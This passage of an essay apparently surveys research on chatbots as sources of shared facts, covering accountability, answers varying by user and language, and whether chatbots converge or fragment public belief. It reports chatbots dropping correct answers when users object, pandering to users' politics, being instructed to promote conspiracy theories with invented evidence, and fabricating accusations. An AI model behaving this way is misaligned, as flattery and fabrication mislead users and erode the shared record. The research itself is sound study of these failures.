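This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's errors are as easy to anticipate or correct as those of an expert or a newspaper. People know that a heart specialist is a better guide to heart disease than to tax law, and the specialist usually knows it too. A chatbot answers questions on both subjects in the same tone, and its accuracy on each may change with the next update. A newspaper's error is public, so rival journalists, other readers and the people it concerns can notice it, while a chatbot's error may appear in a single private conversation.

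These are differences of degree. Newspapers leave many errors uncorrected, and some experts speak confidently far outside their field. A chatbot with published test results on narrow subjects, retested after every update, could be a better source on those subjects than a careless newspaper. The comparison with newspapers therefore supports trusting a particular chatbot on subjects where there is evidence that it is reliable, but not trusting chatbots in general.

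### Earning trust and answering for errors

Marchal and colleagues set out what such evidence might include. They want AI systems to meet three conditions:

- Competence. Developers and outside experts would agree on a minimum standard for each subject before wide release. They would also test whether a system keeps its knowledge up to date. A model that learns that Leo XIV is the new pope should also revise its answers about the Catholic Church's views where they depend on who is pope.
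- Falsifiability. A system should be able to show its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources, and state what would make its conclusion wrong.
- Virtuous behaviour. It should avoid false statements, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its answers in the light of new evidence. Marchal and colleagues count the behaviour itself, whatever does or doesn't go on inside the system.

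The standards for separate subjects would solve much of the thermometer problem. It is harder to rely on a model showing its evidence. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation rather than a faithful account of how it reached its answer. They also cite research in which people became too trusting simply because they were given an explanation. Their employer sells language models and so has an interest in people trusting them, but the conditions are demanding, and they say current models don't fully meet them.

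Li and colleagues also argue that trustworthiness depends on the institutions around a system, including ways to correct errors and compensate for harm. They mention a passenger who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for reimbursement after flying. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

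The airline's responsibility was fairly clear because its chatbot had misinformed a customer about the airline's own rules, which cost him money. Other cases that Li and colleagues describe are harder. ChatGPT told a Norwegian man who asked about himself that he had murdered his children. It also included an American law professor in a list of sexual harassers, citing a Washington Post article that didn't exist. A warning that chatbots make mistakes may protect users who read it, but it does little for someone falsely accused in an answer. That person may never learn of the answer, and even if they do, the company may be unable to correct it. OpenAI told Max Schrems that it couldn't correct false answers about his date of birth.

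When a model gets a birthday wrong, the harm is usually too small for anyone to seek compensation, so in practice nobody answers for the error. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want human reviewers with clearly defined responsibility in high-stakes work. Such reviewers could restore the kind of assurance that Moran describes, but they would have to check the answer, so this doesn't help someone who wants to rely on an unchecked one.

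Marchal and colleagues propose a public log of significant model updates and retractions of demonstrably false answers. It could serve the same purpose as an almanac's list of errors, but it would include only errors somebody had noticed, and the model might still repeat them.

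## Whether different people are given the same facts

A published list of errors helps an almanac's readers because they all have the same almanac. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers and may never see each other's. The fifth test of a record, whether everyone can consult the same version, therefore needs its own evidence.

Two different answers from a chatbot contradict each other only if they couldn't both be true. If one person learns that Richard Feynman was born in Queens and another learns that he was born in 1918, both have learned a true fact. But if one reads that he was born on 11 May and the other reads 12 May, at least one of them has a false date. The selection of facts can also affect what people believe, even when every sentence they read is true. Someone who reads only about a vaccine's side effects and someone who reads only about the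 disease it prevents may reach opposite conclusions.

An answer can depend on who the user seems to be, whether they object, which language they ask in, and which chatbot they use. Answers also vary by chance when one person asks the same question twice, so a study of differences between people has to show more variation than chance alone produces.

### Who the user seems to be

*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for facts on 15 topics, such as housing costs, gun control and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. It asked each question 100 times, each time describing a different user by age, sex, education, occupation and so on. The users came from a set of invented people that resembles the American population.

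A program then turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two answers with lists $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, the similarity is

$$\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Average similarity ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4. Answers were most alike on the US trade deficit (0.92) and least alike on housing costs (0.82).

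These scores include ordinary chance variation. As a control, the researchers gave each model the same user description and the same question about genetically modified food 100 times. For 20 of the 25 models, answers differed more between users than in the control. If the descriptions had no effect, a result that lopsided would occur only about once in 500 times. But when the researchers compared only the names of organisations and other entities in the answers, this was true of 14 of the 25 models, which is close to the half expected by chance. The control is also limited to one topic, on which answers were more uniform than average even between different users, so comparing it with answers on all 15 topics would exaggerate the effect.

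Banyas and colleagues conclude that the descriptions of users mostly changed what the answers emphasized. When asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Qwen3-Max began some answers with facts about enforcement and others with the border's length. The average age was 39 for users who got the enforcement facts first and 21 for those who got the length first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card.

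Their measure is poor at detecting contradictions, though. Two sentences that give different birthdays for the same person would probably score as very similar, because they differ only in the date. An analogy about library cards lowers the score without changing any fact.

Real users seldom introduce themselves with their age and occupation. *AI Pandering* (2026), a political science preprint, used simulated users who did not state their ideology. Language models played people with various political views and talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. Random drift would have produced this about half the time, so the effect ranged from modest to large. It appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views.

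The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users, which is a difference in selection, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The difference in confidence is harder to classify. If a chatbot tells one person that a vaccine is almost certainly safe and another that it is probably safe, the statements don't contradict each other. But the evidence is the same in both conversations, so at most one level of confidence can be right.

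Chatbots differ in how much they adapt to the user. The campaign group Global Witness tested several chatbots with two invented users in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025). The Nerve reported that users who had expressed doubts about vaccines and Covid received climate denial content. But Radio Free (2025) reported that Meta AI made similar recommendations to both users, and that ChatGPT added a warning when it recommended climate sceptics.

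### What happens when the user objects

In November 2026 UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented a report on AI and climate science at the COP31 climate conference. The best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style questions correctly. Researchers then disputed correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and fabricating evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), every model abandoned some correct answers, and some models endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

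The models didn't give up everything. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) puts the fall in accuracy at 31–35 percentage points, so they abandoned roughly a third of their correct answers. About eight in ten of those changes came after a single objection, before the user had offered any evidence. One objection was therefore enough to overturn a quarter of the correct answers, or slightly more. (Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, gives eight in ten as the share of models that changed their answers, but it is a share of the changes.)

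A chatbot should sometimes change its answer. If it gets a user's birthday wrong and the user corrects it, it should accept the correction, because the user has better evidence. Accepting fabricated evidence is also partly excusable when the model can't look it up. But a user who says only "I don't think that's right" about carbon dioxide has offered almost no new evidence. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, calls this readiness to agree a design flaw and blames training incentives. The people who rate answers during training may favour agreement.

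In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what models do when users object. In their opening example, a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK. The user calls this completely false, and the model apologises and names Edinburgh. To see how common such reversals are, they put 2,310 scripted challenges to each of 14 models, one per conversation.

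| What the model did with its claim | Share of responses | What the objecting user is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it | 65% | The same claim as everyone else |
| Softened it | 18.4% | The same claim, with more doubt |
| Dropped it | 15.1% | No claim |
| Replaced it | 1.5% | A different claim |

Outright replacement of a claim, as in the London example, was therefore rare. Users who objected usually got the same claim as users who didn't. Otherwise, they mostly got a weaker claim or none. Models apologised in 33% of responses but kept their original claim in 59% of those, so an apology was a poor guide to whether the claim had changed.

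These averages hide large differences. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of responses, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The averages also say less about facts than they seem to, because only 630 of the 2,310 challenges concerned questions with a single correct answer. The rest disputed explanations or advice. And since the researchers didn't count only correct first answers, some of the retreats may have been improvements. Finally, another language model sorted the responses, and it agreed with a human expert on the fate of the claim 71% of the time. (Two human experts agreed with each other 69% of the time.)

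The climate study found worse results, partly because its simulated users kept arguing. Persistent pressure has a large effect on small models. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed such models for up to four rounds to accept a specific false answer. Llama 3.2 3B adopted that answer in 96% of the cases where it had first given the right one. Larger versions of Qwen 3.5 adopted the false answer less often. On 78 questions that three versions all answered correctly at first, the rate was 45 percentage points lower for the 9-billion-weight version than for the 2-billion-weight version. Alnasser and colleagues found no such simple relationship between a model's capability and its response to a challenge.

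People who already doubt a well-established fact are the most likely to get a different version of it from a chatbot, whereas an encyclopedia entry stays the same when a reader disagrees with it.

### The same question in two languages

Some differences are unrelated to the user's opinions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the research organisation the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 on elections in ten American states. The researchers turned on web search and asked 15 questions per state, of the kind ordinary voters ask, in English and in Spanish. They compared the answers with official sources.

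In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 12% of the total in English and 18% in Spanish, which accounts for 6 points of the 16-point gap. Most of the gap came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed.

So the difference between English and Spanish was more often one of selection than of contradiction, but that doesn't make it harmless. The researchers counted an answer as incomplete only if a voter who followed it could run into trouble, for example by missing a deadline or omitting a required step. Someone who reads a true account of postal voting that doesn't mention the identification requirement may lose their vote just as surely as someone who reads the wrong date. (There were wrong dates too. Twice, Meta's Muse Spark placed Election Day on 4 November 2026, a day late.)

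The choice of model mattered more than the language. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and 82% of the Spanish ones, while Muse Spark did so for 61% and 38%. A Spanish speaker using GPT-5.5 got accurate and complete answers more often than an English speaker using Muse Spark, Grok, Claude or DeepSeek.

The researchers asked each question only once per model and language. With 150 questions in each language, chance could explain GPT-5.5's seven-point drop, but it can't plausibly explain a 16-point gap across 900 answers in each language. The researchers also chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide.

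Another 50 questions in each language contained false or misleading claims about matters such as voting machines and noncitizen voting. Models refuted these claims at similarly high rates in both languages, and in English no model affirmed them more than 4% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also reports good results on 30 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. So people who bring a popular false belief to a chatbot will often get the same correction as everyone else, at least in its first reply. These claims may be relatively easy to refute because fact-checkers have already written about many of them. GPT-5 did much worse when Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in a fresh news story.

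In the climate study, five models answered an average of 88.6% of questions correctly in English and about the same share in Spanish, French and Portuguese. The average was 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A Swahili speaker who asked 100 of these questions would get about ten more wrong answers than an English speaker.

According to Kitson, the report attributes such differences to the quantity and quality of training text in each language. This could also explain why answers in Spanish were good on climate science and bad on elections. There is a lot of Spanish text about the greenhouse effect, but probably much less about Ohio's rules for postal ballots. Search can make the problem worse, as it did for news questions in Hindi.

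### Five models and 997 claims

Two people who share a language and an outlook may still use different chatbots. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave five leading models with web search 1,000 recent claims that people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking company. Each model had to choose one of five verdicts: True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. On the 997 claims with usable verdicts from all five, at least one model dissented 63% of the time. (An earlier version, with other claims and a four-point scale, put the figure at about two thirds.)

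Many of these disagreements were small.

| Gap between the two furthest verdicts | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five say True | 37% |
| One step | True and Mostly True | 40% |
| Two steps | True and Mixed | 12% |
| Three steps | True and Mostly False | 8% |
| Four steps | True and False | 3% |

A one-step gap is generally a difference of emphasis. Two models may agree on every fact behind a claim but disagree about whether a small omission makes it only "Mostly True". When the earlier version appeared, the commenter simonw gave an example in kostaj's Hacker News discussion *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*. One model rated the claim that all almonds are grown in California as misleading and the others rated it as false, but this doesn't suggest that they disagreed about where almonds grow.

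On 109 claims, or 11%, the answers contradicted each other in the ordinary sense. They were three or four steps apart, so one person would read that the claim was true or mostly true and another that it was false or mostly false.

The 63% also overstates how often two people would get different verdicts, because it counts every claim on which the five models did not all give the same verdict. On average across the ten possible pairs, two models gave the same verdict on about 64% of claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 agreed most often, on 76% of claims, while Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research agreed least often, on 49%.

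Models agreed more on clear-cut claims. All five gave the same verdict about half the time when most chose True or False, but in fewer than one case in ten when most chose one of the three middle verdicts. Their verdicts differed by two or more steps least often on history claims (13%) and most often on health claims (30%).

A user can't tell from one chatbot's confident tone whether other chatbots would agree. The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of answers. On the 451 claims where all five did so, the rate of gaps of two or more steps fell to 3%. But someone who uses one chatbot sees only one rating, and the models use the scale differently. Gemini rated its confidence at 10 on 69% of the claims, while Claude Fable 5 did so on 18%.

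Jordanov and colleagues had no answer key, so they measured how often the models agreed, not how often they were right. They argue that disagreement sets a minimum for error, since two different verdicts can't both be the best one. This argument is convincing when one model answers True and another answers False. It is much weaker when the answers are True and Mostly True, because the boundary is vague and human fact-checkers disagree too. They asked each model about each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may be chance variation in a model's answers. Jordanov runs Lenz, which has an interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single model.

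The sample overrepresents claims that someone doubted, because people rarely ask fact-checkers to confirm well-known facts. Chatbots can agree far more on plainer questions, as Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash did in the Stanford test of news questions.

Even people who use the same brand of chatbot can get contradictory answers. Full Fact asked several chatbots about AI-generated images of the Earth, then asked again after publishing an article that debunked the images. The second time, one Gemini model used the article to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still gave incorrect information.

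### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers simulate users so that they can change one thing at a time. If two simulated users differ only in occupation and get different answers, the cause must be either occupation or chance. Real conversations, such as those in the WildChat collection that *AI Pandering* also examines, differ in wording, topic and length all at once.

Simulations can exaggerate the problem, because most people aren't political extremists and most don't dispute a correct answer. If one user in 20 (an invented figure) objects to a correct statement about the climate, and the chatbot withdraws it in a quarter of those cases, only about one user in 80 ends up with a different version. Simulating a user who objects every time can show how a chatbot responds to pressure, but not how often real users apply it.

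Simulations can also understate the problem. De la Fuente and colleagues asked every question without an account, a memory or earlier messages, and they point out that real users' saved profiles and previous chats shape the answers they get. *AI Pandering* had to build up a user's politics within a conversation, but a chatbot with memory might already have that information when the conversation starts.

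A chatbot's memory software saves notes about the user or searches past conversations, then adds some of this material to the context along with the new question, without changing the model's weights. A remembered occupation therefore reaches the model in much the same way as the descriptions in *ConsistencyAI*. Supplying such descriptions with a question is an artificial feature of that experiment, but it becomes realistic when memory is switched on.

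A past dispute could also affect which facts a user is given. Dutta and colleagues took 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a false correction, and asked the original question again. The model answered correctly 16 times with the whole conversation in its context, 23 times when they removed the user's pressure but kept the original question and answer, and 42 times when the context held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. So in most cases it could still produce the right answer. The other models they tested this way showed no reliable difference, and all the models were small. But if a chatbot's memory brought an old argument into a new conversation, a user who had once persuaded the chatbot to accept a false correction might keep getting the false answer.

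Personalising a model's style may also affect the accuracy of its answers. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute retrained five models to sound warmer, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that the warm versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. If a company made its chatbot friendlier in a similar way, users who chose the friendlier tone might get less accurate answers without knowing that their choice affected accuracy.

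Some personalisation makes answers more accurate. Voters in Pennsylvania and Ohio who ask when they must register should get different dates, and a chatbot can use a stored location to give the right one. Access to the user's location might also have prevented the mistakes about UK rules in Full Fact's ten-week test. A voter's politics should not change the registration date a chatbot gives, because Republicans and Democrats in Ohio have the same deadline.

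Researchers could use this distinction to test memory on real accounts. They would ask the same chatbot complete questions, with the state already named, many times with memory on and many times with it off, and count contradictions separately from changes of emphasis. If any contradictions appeared more often with memory on, the user's history would have changed a fact that doesn't depend on the user.

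## Whether chatbots strengthen or weaken a shared factual baseline

A society's shared factual baseline consists of the facts that people accept and can expect one another to accept. If contradictory answers from chatbots weaken this baseline, they may harm the whole society and not only the people they mislead. Some writers expect chatbots to weaken the baseline, while others expect them to rebuild it.

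### What makes a fact shared

Some residents of a street want to pay for a flood wall, and others would rather spend the money on repairing the road. They can argue about this and take a vote, provided they all accept that the street flooded in 1968. If half of them believe it has never flooded, they will argue about whether it did instead of what to spend the money on.

People can share a factual baseline without agreeing on values. Hannah Arendt illustrated this in her essay "Truth and Politics" (1967) with a story about Georges Clemenceau, who led France at the end of the First World War. When asked whom future historians would blame for the war, he said he didn't know, but they would not say that Belgium had invaded Germany.

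Suppose two neighbours each ask a chatbot about floods and get the same true answer. Neither knows that the other asked, so each may expect the other to deny the flood and may not propose a flood wall. Mentioning it to each other would solve the problem, as would a flood mark in a place everyone walks past.

In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis explained how something like a flood mark creates common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on. A fact $F$ is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs $A$ meets three conditions:

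1. Everyone has reason to believe that $A$ holds.
2. $A$ indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that $A$ holds.
3. $A$ indicates to everyone that $F$ is true.

Here $A$ is the presence of the mark on the wall and $F$ is the flood. A shared baseline requires less than common knowledge, since people only have to accept the fact and expect others to accept it.

A source that people read alone can still support a shared baseline. An encyclopedia can meet Lewis's conditions because its readers know that every copy of the edition is the same. But neither neighbour can safely infer from one chatbot answer what the other would be told about a little-known flood, though they probably could for the capital of France.

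The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976) that if two people start from the same assumptions, reason correctly, and have common knowledge of the probability each assigns to a claim, those probabilities must be equal. For example, suppose two neighbours each think there is a 50% chance that their street flooded. They ask different chatbots, each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. One chatbot answers yes and the other no, so one neighbour is now 90% confident that the street flooded and the other only 10%. Once they compare answers, the evidence on each side is equally good, so both should return to 50%. If they never compare, they can go on disagreeing without either making a mistake in reasoning.

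A shared baseline can also be false. An assistant that everyone in a country consults might date the first free election to 1921, when it took place in 1922. If everyone accepts 1921 and expects everyone else to, they can still debate what the election achieved, but they will celebrate its centenary a year early, and an archivist who finds ballot papers dated 1922 will seem mistaken.

### The baseline that television provided

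The usual example of a strong shared baseline is American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews cites research from the mid-1960s which found that 90% of television sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts. Viewers could assume that many of their neighbours had heard the same news that evening. Reference books spread facts more slowly, but they also gave all their readers the same entry.

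This baseline was incomplete and unfair. The networks relied heavily on official sources and kept to a narrow range of opinion. In 1961, CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) credits the old system with broad agreement on basic facts, but adds that the system helped the government wage a war "in the name of lies". According to Public Seminar's *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), wealthy and well-connected elites controlled most of what the mass media produced. People whose lives the networks rarely covered could know that something was true and that most viewers had never heard of it.

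The networks' share of the dinner-time audience had fallen to 75% by the mid-1970s, before the first dedicated cable news channels, so social media can't have started the decline. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) argues that social media amplified political polarisation but didn't cause it, and exposes people to more viewpoints than newspapers or television do. If that is right, chatbots may have less damage to undo than the optimists suppose.

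### The argument that chatbots bring beliefs together

In January 2026 an American immigration officer shot and killed Renée Good, who was driving her car in Minneapolis. Elon Musk claimed on X, the social network he owns, that she had tried to run people over. Someone asked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's own company, whether the video supported this, and Grok answered that it didn't. Matthews notes that Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave similar answers. He calls chatbots a "converging" medium, like network television, and social media a diverging one. The British philosopher Dan Williams made a related case in March 2026, arguing that chatbots shift influence from the general public back to experts. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

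1. A few models answer a large share of people's questions.
2. Their developers train them on similar text in similar ways, so their answers are similar.
3. Customers pay for accuracy, so companies have a commercial reason to provide it.
4. Models lean towards expert opinion.
5. They explain it patiently to one person at a time, and people change their minds.
- Conclusion: As people turn from social media to chatbots, their factual beliefs move closer together and closer to expert opinion.

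There is good evidence that a few models dominate. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* puts ChatGPT's audience at about 900 million people a week and notes that few organisations can afford to train a leading model. It also reports that researchers move between the same few companies and take their methods with them.

It is also plausible that chatbot companies have a commercial incentive to be accurate. As Vox puts it, a law firm won't pay for false summaries of case law, however entertaining. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams on the legal and reputational risks of spreading falsehoods. Social media companies, by contrast, earn money from attention, and a false post can attract as much of it as a true one. But a chatbot company that fails to win business customers might copy social media companies and sell flattery to consumers. Sycophancy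 is also Matthews's main reason for doubt, though he suspects it leads to serious delusions only in a minority of users, after very long conversations.

According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his experience of using chatbots. His argument also has a gap, because its five premises, even if all true, show only that people's beliefs would become more alike. The two neighbours already agree about the flood, and the premises don't show that they would come to know it.

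### When people ask Grok whether a post is true

Anyone on X can tag Grok or a similar account run by Perplexity, an AI search company, and ask whether a post is true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

On posts that both bots had rated, their ratings agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third or so, they disagreed less sharply. Vox cites this study as evidence of convergence because the bots agreed in a majority of cases, but the majority was small. Posts that people put to both bots may be more contentious than most, which would lower the agreement. The five models that judged claims for the fact-checking company Lenz also disagreed often, though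 they seldom gave opposite answers.

Renault and colleagues then compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the humans' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The models therefore tend to agree with expert opinion, but the version of Grok that people used on X did so less than the best available version.

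In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This is evidence that people change their minds even without a long conversation.

### Experiments on conspiracy beliefs

The strongest evidence that chatbots can change people's minds comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the theory with a chatbot and rated their belief again. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what made it persuasive.

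| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the chatbot argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 points |
| They told the chatbot to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| They told it to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They warned participants that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

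Removing the evidence was the only change that made a clear difference, though the other comparisons could have missed differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. In a second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 after a single message written for that person, and by 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. The conversations also worked on people who didn't trust AI, though somewhat less well than on those who did.

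Costello and colleagues conclude that people revise these beliefs mainly because they receive relevant evidence, and that humans with the same evidence might persuade them as well as chatbots do. This supports the claim about patient explanation, but patience matters less than Matthews and Williams suggest, since one message achieved most of the effect.

The change was also partial. In the second experiment, 23% of the people who began above 50 ended below it after a conversation, meaning they now leaned towards thinking the theory false. In everyday life, a believer would first have to raise the subject with a chatbot. Encouragingly, the version closest to ordinary use, in which the chatbot only informed people, worked about as well as deliberate persuasion.

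Chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories that are still forming. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, in September 2025. Conversations with a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs compared with control conditions, which included reading a fact sheet. Some analyses found that belief in other conspiracy theories was still reduced one to two months later, but some did not.

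A personal conversation may therefore persuade people better than a fact sheet, but a fact sheet that everyone receives has an advantage in building a shared baseline, because each reader knows what the others have read. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory in a private chat doesn't know whether anyone else has.

### The argument that chatbots drive people apart

Pessimists start from the same technology and emphasise other features of it:

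1. Private conversations replace public sources, so people no longer see what others are told.
2. Owners can tilt their chatbots' answers, and not all in the same direction.
3. People choose assistants that suit their views, and the assistants then adapt to them.
4. Faced with conflicting answers, people stop believing that facts can be settled.
- Conclusion: Fewer facts remain that people accept and can expect others to accept.

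Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* takes this furthest, asking why anyone would write one article for two readers when a model can as easily write one for each. The four premises are largely independent. The first, for instance, if true, weakens the shared baseline even when every answer is accurate, because people can't tell which facts others have learned.

### Private answers and public notes

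X is a useful place to test the first premise because it has both chatbots and a public system of correction. Volunteers write Community Notes to correct posts or add context, and a note appears under a post once raters who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Everyone who sees the post can then see the note.

Grok's replies are public as well, but few people see them. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 replies from March to May 2025. The median reply was displayed 44 times and received no likes, reposts or responses. Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok may function more as a private resource than a public one.

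Grok is much faster than the volunteers, though. It typically replied within three minutes of a request, whereas helpful notes typically appeared 21 hours after the post. It also covers far more posts. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), 84.4% of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about had no Community Note, displayed or not. Only 968 had a note on display, compared with 30,390 answers from Grok.

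Most of these posts, then, had no public correction for Grok to replace. But Grok may also be reducing the number of Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok arrived on X to project Community Notes activity without it. Over the next three months, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Something else may have caused the shortfall, and Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok requests were no less likely to get a helpful note.

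Chatbots such as Grok can also confirm for users that a post is true, which Community Notes do not. X displays only notes that classify a post as misleading, so it showed none of the 2,981 notes that volunteers wrote to confirm that posts in the *Fact-check?* sample were accurate. A shared baseline needs confirmations as well as corrections, since people also have to know which facts are not in dispute.

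### What owners can do to answers

A company can bias its chatbot's answers with hidden instructions, and users would struggle to notice. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how well this could work. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told chatbots to argue for or against it.

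With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The truth had no clear advantage on average, although arguments against a theory produced more of the very large changes. Of the chatbot's factual claims in favor of the theories, 23% were false.

The researchers then told the same model to use only accurate arguments. Belief in the theory now rose by 4.6 points when the model argued for it, and still fell by 11.0 when the model argued against it. The rise was smaller than the fall partly because the model sometimes began collecting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But it could also mislead people with true statements by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts side by side. A chatbot's owner might therefore be able to tilt its answers without making it lie, and a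 user who checked every sentence might find nothing wrong.

In the last experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but this offers limited protection against a developer who wants to mislead users.

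xAI, Musk's company, has shown that tilting a model can also go wrong. According to The Argument, xAI updated Grok in 2025 to make "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that the media were biased. Within days it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI reversed many of the changes. The Argument also cites a New York Times analysis in which Grok had moved to the right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. These are mostly matters of opinion, so they don't show whether xAI could change Grok's answers on plain facts. But they suggest that an owner can shift a model on some subjects without ruining it.

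In the last of these experiments, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favor fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by about 22. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would post in its favor rose by less than 9 points, an increase that chance could explain. If real users behave like these participants, corrected beliefs may become public more often than false ones. This matters because people learn what others accept partly from public posts. But people who believe a falsehood without posting about it still vote and make other decisions based on it.

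### Choosing an assistant and giving up on facts

People already seem to choose chatbots along political lines. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true for Perplexity. When the researchers told participants in their survey experiment which chatbot had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

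So far, choosing a chatbot this way hasn't guaranteed answers the user will like. Both bots rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats, so Grok's mostly Republican users got much the same message as Perplexity's mostly Democratic ones. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the premise, though companies could change how their bots respond. The experiments with simulated users and objections show that chatbots can also adapt to the person using them, which could divide people who use the same brand.

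The claim that people will stop believing in facts has the weakest support. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *The Verification Crisis*, surveyed 21 experts on AI and disinformation, most of them in Europe. One policy adviser feared that people would "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether". The survey covers experts' fears, mainly about fake videos and mass-produced text, and doesn't measure what the public believes.

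Chatbots might weaken a shared factual baseline by giving people contradictory answers about the same event. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views on X, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Chopra (2025), in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*, reports that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers to people who tried to check claims about the war. Someone who saw several of these answers might reasonably conclude that nobody could tell what had happened.

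But Arendt was writing about people who realise they are constantly being lied to. A person who gets a single confident answer in private may not suspect a lie. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people's trust in AI rose after the conversation, even when the chatbot had been misleading them. This fits the other way a shared baseline could weaken, in which people keep their trust and come to believe different things. The conspiracy experiments are also evidence against widespread despair about facts, since people who had given up on evidence would be unlikely to respond to it so readily.

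### Agreeing on an error

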